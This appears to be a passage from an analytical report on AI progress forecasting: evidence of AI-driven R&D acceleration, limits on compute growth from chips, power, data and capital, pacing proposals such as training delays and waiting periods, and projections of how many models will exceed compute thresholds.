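Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Differing uses of the term may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, while Kavukcuoglu used it for AI that helps people build the next model. He may also have had newer models in mind. But the interview gave no measurements, so the October report remains the better evidence.

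The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. After 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the acceleration by October 2026 probably came from using AI in research.

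The choice of index may affect the result. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, whose scores for the best models depend more on mathematics. An index weighted towards coding is a reasonable guide to whether AI can help with research, but it could overstate progress in other skills.

METR's attribution to AI is harder to check. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, a 12-fold productivity gain while progress doubled would fall between the AI Futures Project's figure of eight and Anthropic's of 40. But such self-reports are unreliable, and not everyone used that model. Kwa (2026) used the amount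 of code to estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive by the second quarter. That estimate assumes the extra code was as useful as earlier code, and others at METR disagreed with it.

METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Outsiders can't examine the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and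 could help others speed up too.

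## What could slow the drivers, and how much would progress slow?

The leading developers have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year. Shortages of chips, electricity or finished data centers could slow this growth, as could new laws or the developers' own decisions to wait. None of these looks likely to stop it altogether. How much progress would slow depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly.

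### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined in 2024 whether training compute for the largest runs could keep growing 4× a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030. For each resource that could limit growth, Epoch AI estimated how much one developer could obtain for a single run and how large a run that would allow.

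| Constraint | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the time a network needs to process a batch of data and learn from it. The network has to work through batches one after another, so beyond some point adding chips can't shorten a training run. Epoch AI expected power to be the first real limit and chips the second.

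Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by the end of 2030, and that is still within reach. If GPT-6 Astra used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow 3.6× a year from September 2026 to get there. If Astra used the highest amount estimated earlier, 2.5× a year would be enough. Developers may choose to train smaller models than they could, so the slower growth since early 2025 is evidence against the forecast only if shortages caused it.

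### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor mounted beside stacks of very fast memory. In 2024, production depended mostly on the supply of this memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory. Both are still among the six bottlenecks listed in the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

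Output is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Some suppliers have grown much faster for short periods. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the increase.

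Chip makers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5× a year, they will sell about 80 million in 2027, and cumulative sales will reach about 860 million by the end of 2029. A developer with OpenAI's present share, about 11%, would have about 95 million. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that a single training run in 2030 could use 100 million, so its chip forecast looks reasonable if growth continues. But sustaining 2.5× growth for that long would require far more money (see the headroom argument below).

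### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Total data-centre electricity use would then grow by about 16% a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew much faster in 2025, by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

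The projection would imply a sharp slowdown in compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. By that ratio, the 16 million or so in operation worldwide would use about 150 terawatt-hours a year at full load. The IEA's projected increase for AI is nearly 390 terawatt-hours, which would multiply this by about 3.5 in five years, or 1.29× a year. Epoch AI found that chips do about 1.28× as much work per watt each year, so:

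1.29 × 1.28 ≈ 1.65

By a rough calculation, the IEA's projection implies that the world's AI computing power would grow about 1.65× a year, compared with about 3× in 2025. Developers are planning for much more. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, OpenAI alone would by then use nearly a quarter of the increase the IEA projects by 2030. Either many such plans will be delayed or the projection is too low.

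Delays in connecting to the grid are one reason to expect plans to slip. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The total includes renewable power and storage as well as data centres, which account for less than half of it. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term.

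Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, mostly from natural gas. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that satellite images show many of these projects at an early stage. On-site generators also have difficulty following the large, rapid swings in AI data centres' demand, and gas turbines are scarce, so developers that bypass the grid may still have to wait. Operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, but these reactors are not yet in wide commercial use.

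New US legislation could help with permits, but it can't make turbines or transformers arrive sooner. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026), the act shortens deadlines for federal approvals, changes how transmission lines are planned and generally stops judges from cancelling a project's approval over a faulty environmental review.

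How much power would the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run need? Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, lower-precision arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

If competition kept runs to the 4.6 months calculated earlier for fast algorithmic progress, the same run would need about 9 gigawatts.

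Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. It assumed that the largest company would control a third of this and could put 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. The 30 gigawatts now looks too low, because outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. But the 80% looks too high, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power. With that split, a developer would need about 17 gigawatts in total to have 5.6 gigawatts for training.

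### Construction

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company would need nine times as much power when a new site opened as it had when work began. The company would have to commit to most of that capacity before knowing whether its models would earn enough to pay for it. Edelman and Ho argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that such delays will slow the growth of compute.

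### Training data

Data needs grow more slowly than compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer keeps to that ratio, the compute formula given earlier becomes:

training tokens ≈ √(training compute × 20 / 6)

Ten times as much compute then needs only about 3.2 times as much data. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow 50% by 2030. It thought images, audio and video might triple the usable data. By these estimates, there is just about enough data, although much of the web is poor training material.

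Current designs need more data. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the same run would need about 3.7 quadrillion tokens, several times the text on the web. Developers choose such ratios partly to make models cheap to run, so they could use less data if they had to. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

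Developers can already do much to ease a data shortage by repeating data, having models write more of it, or putting a larger share of compute into reinforcement learning. According to the essay, this last option is probably not a full replacement, since it may mostly draw out abilities from pre-training. Nobody has shown how much synthetic data can help a run of this size, so data is harder to judge as a constraint than power or chips.

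### Running out of headroom

The leading developers' compute can keep growing faster than the industry's total only while other users still hold a large share that could shift to them.

In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute between them and continue to grow at 4× a year while the total grows at 3×. Their share after t years is:

20% × (4/3)^t

That share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The limit comes sooner if more developers grow this fast. On Epoch AI's main assumption, the five largest developers had about 38% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If all five grew at this rate, their combined share would reach 80% by the middle of 2028.

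Once developers have no headroom left, their compute can grow only as fast as chip makers and builders expand the total supply. For compute to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to install four times as much computing power each year as the year before. The price of a unit of computing falls by a factor of 1.3–1.5 each year, so capital spending would have to rise 2.7–3.1× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $19–29 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

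The illustration is sensitive to its growth rates. If the world total grew 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, two developers growing 4× a year would reach 80% of it in three years. But OpenAI's plan for 2027 implies growth of about 2.5× a year in electrical power, or a little over 3× in computing power, and at that rate it would again take about five years. Developers may therefore slow down gradually before they reach any limit. *Slowdown After 2028* comes to a similar conclusion from funding alone. Its author expects the present pace to become unaffordable after about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and thinks that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050.

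The largest training run could keep growing for longer than total compute does, because even Astra's training run probably accounted for only a few per cent of OpenAI's compute spending for the year.

### Deliberate delays

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up to the 2024 study, lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Some developers have also begun to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

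The six-week delay will probably have little effect on capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the project thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the later run can use its findings. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead in six weeks, even if the delay barely changes when anyone reaches a given capability.

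Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause but wants developers to slow down. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Two sets of estimates suggest that waiting periods would do more than the pre-training delay:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
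|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait, presumably because developers have to wait again with each new model. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

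Limits could instead apply to the models themselves. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of prediction error, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but consider it weaker than some alternatives, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses progress outside pre-training, which was the main source of OpenAI's gains in 2025. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research.

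A cap on compute slows progress less than its size suggests. If compute grows 4× a year, losing half of it sets a developer back by six months of growth. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues on similar grounds that US limits on compute would shrink the US lead over China but probably not eliminate it. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US companies' work.

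### Chip rules

Export rules slow only some developers. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them.

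Moonshot, one of those developers, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The estimate comes from people with an interest in the rule and applies to a company that would lose compute. The rule doesn't restrict US developers and could leave more chips for them to rent.

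### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out how a compute slowdown would affect time horizons. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the research equation described earlier, with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, with all growth rates in logarithmic terms:

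growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

If training and experiment compute grow together, it follows that:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows 4× a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.39, the time horizon grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 1.39 ≈ 1.23 a year and doubles every 6.8 months. This is consistent with the doubling time of about seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

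The theory requires γ to be the same at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developer changed the size but kept the methods much the same. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how well each model divided its compute between size and data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

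The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed γ to fall with scale, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

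These dates are already outdated, because time horizons now double every four to five months. The link between the two growth rates is the more lasting result, but it rests on the strong assumption that research depends only on compute. That assumption rules out from the start any acceleration from AI researchers on fixed compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halved while staff numbers kept growing as before, time horizon growth would fall by 45% instead of 50%.

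Evidence from 2026 doesn't fit strict proportionality very well. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's trend, predicts that limits on compute will somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, but that developers will partly offset this by investing more in algorithms.

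Compute would keep growing for a while even if capital spending stopped rising. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because a company that spends the same amount each year still adds to its stock of chips, and each year's chips are better. Suppose the world's compute has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, chips improve 1.3× a year and nobody retires old ones. Total compute would still grow about 1.9× in the first year, 1.6× in the second and 1.5× in the third.

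The next table applies the formula from Whitfill and colleagues to the growth rates in this section. The last column drops their main assumption and assumes instead that algorithms improve 3× a year regardless of how fast compute grows.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Doubling time if algorithms slow with compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' recent growth | 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
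| World growth in 2025 | 3× | 9 months | 8 months |
| Recent growth in chip sales | 2.5× | 10 months | 9 months |
| IEA power projection | 1.65× | 19 months | 11 months |
| Third year of flat capex | 1.5× | 23 months | 12 months |

The current doubling time is shorter than seven months, so the ratios between rows are more useful than the months themselves. Running out of headroom would slow progress by about a fifth to a third if world compute kept growing 2.5–3× a year and algorithms slowed along with it, and by less if algorithms didn't slow. A long freeze in capex would make progress 1.7 to 3.4 times slower than at 4× growth. As described earlier, many past improvements helped only as compute grew, which favours the higher figure. AI's growing role in research favours the lower one, and the slowdown could be smaller still if AI can find better algorithms without many more experiments.

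## How many training runs reach a given level of compute?

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from a few that year to over 200 by 2030. The number of models close in size to the largest one has grown by only about 11% a year. The first count rises faster because its threshold is fixed while the largest run keeps growing, so an amount of compute that only one developer could afford soon becomes common.

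Some laws set thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB-53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models from six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest training run: its hardware cost, the computing speed per dollar, and its length. The other three are the number of notable models released each year, the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute was spread across models in the past.

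The calculation begins with the largest run. Dividing the hardware cost by the cost per chip gives the number of chips, which the formula used earlier for GPT-4 converts into training compute.

Epoch AI put the hardware cost at about $3 billion at the start of 2025. An H100 cost $24,000–48,000 with its share of servers and networking, and Epoch AI assumed 20–60% utilisation and a run of 100 days. Middle values give:

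($3 billion ÷ $36,000) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is somewhat below the estimate for Grok-3. In the median scenario, the hardware costs $200 billion by 2030, price-performance improves about 1.3× a year and runs get about 13% longer each year. The largest run then reaches roughly 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI then estimates the size of other runs relative to the largest. It starts with the distribution of models from 2010 to 2024, in which a few were near the top and many were far below it, and adjusts it to match the expected number of models above a tenth of the largest run. Finally, it draws a year's models at random from the adjusted distribution and counts those above a given compute threshold. For example, suppose the largest run uses 10²⁸ FLOP, developers release 100 notable models that year, and 30% of the distribution lies above a hundredth of the largest run.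 About 30 models would then exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Low scenario | Median scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
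| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The high scenario would need about 700 gigawatts for training alone in 2030 and up to $13 trillion of hardware. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly half of the worldwide AI power capacity that Epoch AI expected.

By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP would be an average amount of compute for a notable model, so the forecast depends more on the total number of models and how compute is spread among them than on the size of the largest run. Using the pattern from one unusual year instead of the average can change the count by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI's predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds when based only on data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when based only on data up to 2019. These tests involved far fewer models than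 the 2030 forecast, so they provide little evidence of accuracy at that scale.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast by projecting total training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their median is 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 such models about a year earlier. Kumar and Manning also expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They assumed that compute would grow 4.1× a year, well above the recent 2.5× growth in chip sales, so their forecast may prove too high even though it is lower than Epoch AI's.

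### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Public data can't yet show which forecast is closer. A list from Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative and could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Adding Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra brings the number above 10²⁶ to four, or five if the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

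That is far below the 24 to 30 models forecast for the end of 2026, but most leading models released since mid-2025 have no public compute estimate. Even the 2025 list has no figure for eight of its 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

A hardware shortage probably did not limit the number of runs. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-equivalent hours, which would cost $100–175 million at the rental prices used earlier. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in less than two days. The five leading developers' chips together could have completed 24 such runs in less than two weeks.

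Other evidence favours a lower count. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first model above 10²⁷ FLOP comes about a year after the first above 10²⁶, which would have been early 2026. The first known model that may have used that much compute, GPT-6 Astra, was not released until September 2026. The scenario also assumes that the number of notable models grows 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows a fall from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Some of that fall may disappear as Epoch AI adds older models to its database. The true count at the end of 2026 is probably between the low scenario's 10 and the median scenario's 30.

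### Fixed and moving thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold has risen steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, rising to 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two more models above that level each month during 2024.

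If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4× to 5× a year, then within 17 to 20 months the largest run will use ten times as much compute as a threshold that only the largest run could reach at first. By then, all the models near the frontier exceed the threshold, and after that the count starts to include mid-sized models, which are much more numerous.

A threshold that moves with the largest run removes this effect. The number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute has grown about 11% a year since 2010. At that rate, there would be 11 such models in 2030, but the trend is weak, and the number rose faster between 2019 and 2024. Kumar and Manning count more models near the frontier but expect less growth, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. They estimate that these large models used about 90% of all training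 compute in 2023.

The two kinds of threshold nearly coincide for now. If Astra used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of its compute is 9 × 10²⁵, close to the fixed threshold of 10²⁶. In the median scenario for 2030, however, 10²⁶ FLOP would be only about a thousandth of the largest run's compute. Most of the 235 models would then be far from the frontier, which affects how many of them could count as attempts at transformative AI.

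### Larger runs or more runs

An illustrative example shows how quickly the number of affordable runs could rise. Suppose a training run that reaches some capability costs $10 billion today, and all developers together have $30 billion a year for such runs, enough for three. Price-performance improves 1.49× a year and efficiency 3×. After two years, the same capability costs:

$10 billion ÷ (1.49 × 3)² ≈ $0.5 billion

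If total training budgets grow 3× a year, they reach $270 billion, which pays for:

$270 billion ÷ $0.5 billion ≈ 540 runs

The number of affordable runs rises 180-fold because training costs fall 20-fold and budgets grow ninefold. The result is very sensitive to how fast efficiency grows, with about 240 runs at 2× a year and 6,000 at 10×. Better algorithms don't make a given number of FLOP cheaper, so developers could afford only 60 runs with the same physical compute as the original. Counting runs above a fixed FLOP threshold therefore understates how fast the number of runs at a fixed capability could grow.

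Developers could also spend the $270 billion on fewer, larger runs:

| Cost of each run | Number of runs | Effective compute of each run, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 540 | 1× |
| $10 billion | 27 | 20× |
| $90 billion | 3 | 180× |

The number of models near the frontier has grown slowly, which suggests that leading developers choose something close to the last row. At 11% a year, three runs would become fewer than four after two years, so almost all of the gain would go toward making each run larger.

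A developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it needs, so a second run of the same size with the same methods adds little, but a larger run produces a better model. By the Llama figures used earlier, 180 times as much effective compute would add 18 to 29 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. There are several runs near the frontier mostly because competing developers each need their own model.

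Developers carry out many smaller runs, largely as experiments to prepare for a big one. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits the compute. Large runs also take chips away from other work. In the same article, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He thought this would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and serving users. The best size for a run is therefore usually smaller than the largest a developer could manage.

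### Can smaller developers catch up?

Cheaper training helps developers with small budgets too, but the leaders spend more each year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the performance gap will eventually shrink even though the compute gap keeps growing.

They compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows 3.57× a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on a run. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8×. Effective compute therefore grows about 14× a year for the leader and 3.9× for the meek developer. Using a scaling law based on DeepMind's Chinchilla work, the difference between their prediction errors is:

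gap = 1070 × (C_meek^(−0.155) − C_leader^(−0.155))

If both start at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader has 70 times as much effective compute. After ten years, the leader has over 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. By then, both models are close to the error that no amount of compute removes. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the one Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

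The evidence that low-budget models are catching up with the best ones is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But that is the price of running a model, and a user with a small budget can benefit from a model that was expensive to train. For training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Their argument also relies on a scaling law for how well models predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain.

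A small difference in prediction error may also matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes the three earlier researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a benchmark, the gap always closes eventually, because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute, and few measures grow that slowly.

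In one example, two software engineers want different things from an AI model. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. As accuracy approaches 100%, this engineer gains less and less from a more expensive model. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible. Task length has no obvious limit, so the leading model keeps its advantage for this engineer.

Time horizons show how a small developer can make progress and still fall behind. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45% gives these results at the growth rates above:

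| Developer | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 14× | 3.3× |
| Meek developer | 3.9× | 1.9× |

The ratio of the leader's horizon to the meek developer's would grow by a factor of 1.8 every year. But the meek developer's own horizon would double about every 13 months, so it could eventually complete any task of a fixed length. The meek developer's own progress may matter more than the widening gap for a dangerous capability that causes most of its harm once a model reaches a certain level. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many developers could eventually reach such a level, and that restricting a rival's access to chips would then only delay the rival.

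The argument assumes that all developers benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, smaller developers will catch up more slowly, though the long-run result holds as long as some progress is shared. Even a tiny lead can be valuable, for example when a government gives a contract to whichever company has the best model.

In practice, followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This supports the meek-models argument only indirectly, because Z.ai's budget isn't fixed and followers can learn from the leaders' models. The catch-up rates measured earlier, some above 10× a year, also include such advantages and suggest that well-funded followers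 could reach an existing level sooner than this simple model implies.

### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI can count only models that the public knows about. Its count misses models that companies use internally and never reveal, as well as runs that failed or that developers abandoned. Other models appear in the count late. It does not include experiments as separate models. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run, but their number better indicates how many ideas developers try than the number of released models does.

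The projection covers only notable models, so it can also miss smaller public ones. When Epoch AI published it, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had specific compute estimates. Epoch AI therefore warns that the total could be four or more times its projection for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. In the median scenario, 10²⁶ FLOP would be that far below the largest run by 2030, so the actual number of models above it could be closer to 1,000 than to the projected 235.

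Errors in compute estimates can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The count also depends on when a new version counts as a new model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because R1 started from V3's weights. EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. That rule would have excluded most post-trained versions when post-training took about 1% of the compute, but it could include many more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share.

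Outsiders often can't tell which models share a base. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* discusses the summaries that the EU AI Act requires developers to publish. If OpenAI built Sol on Luna, it might not need a separate summary for Sol, but the lab plans to treat such models as separate in future assessments. The public record of large models also remains incomplete despite the legal duty to publish, and the lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer.

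## Do more and larger training runs make transformative AI more likely?

Larger training runs probably raise the chance of transformative AI. Extra runs of the same size raise it much less, because developers use similar methods, so their runs are likely to fail for the same reasons. Nobody can put a reliable number on either effect without knowing how much compute a transformative model needs. Forecasters have tried to address this by estimating the requirement from biology, treating the history of AI as a series of failed trials, or looking at how fast compute is growing.

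### Biological anchors

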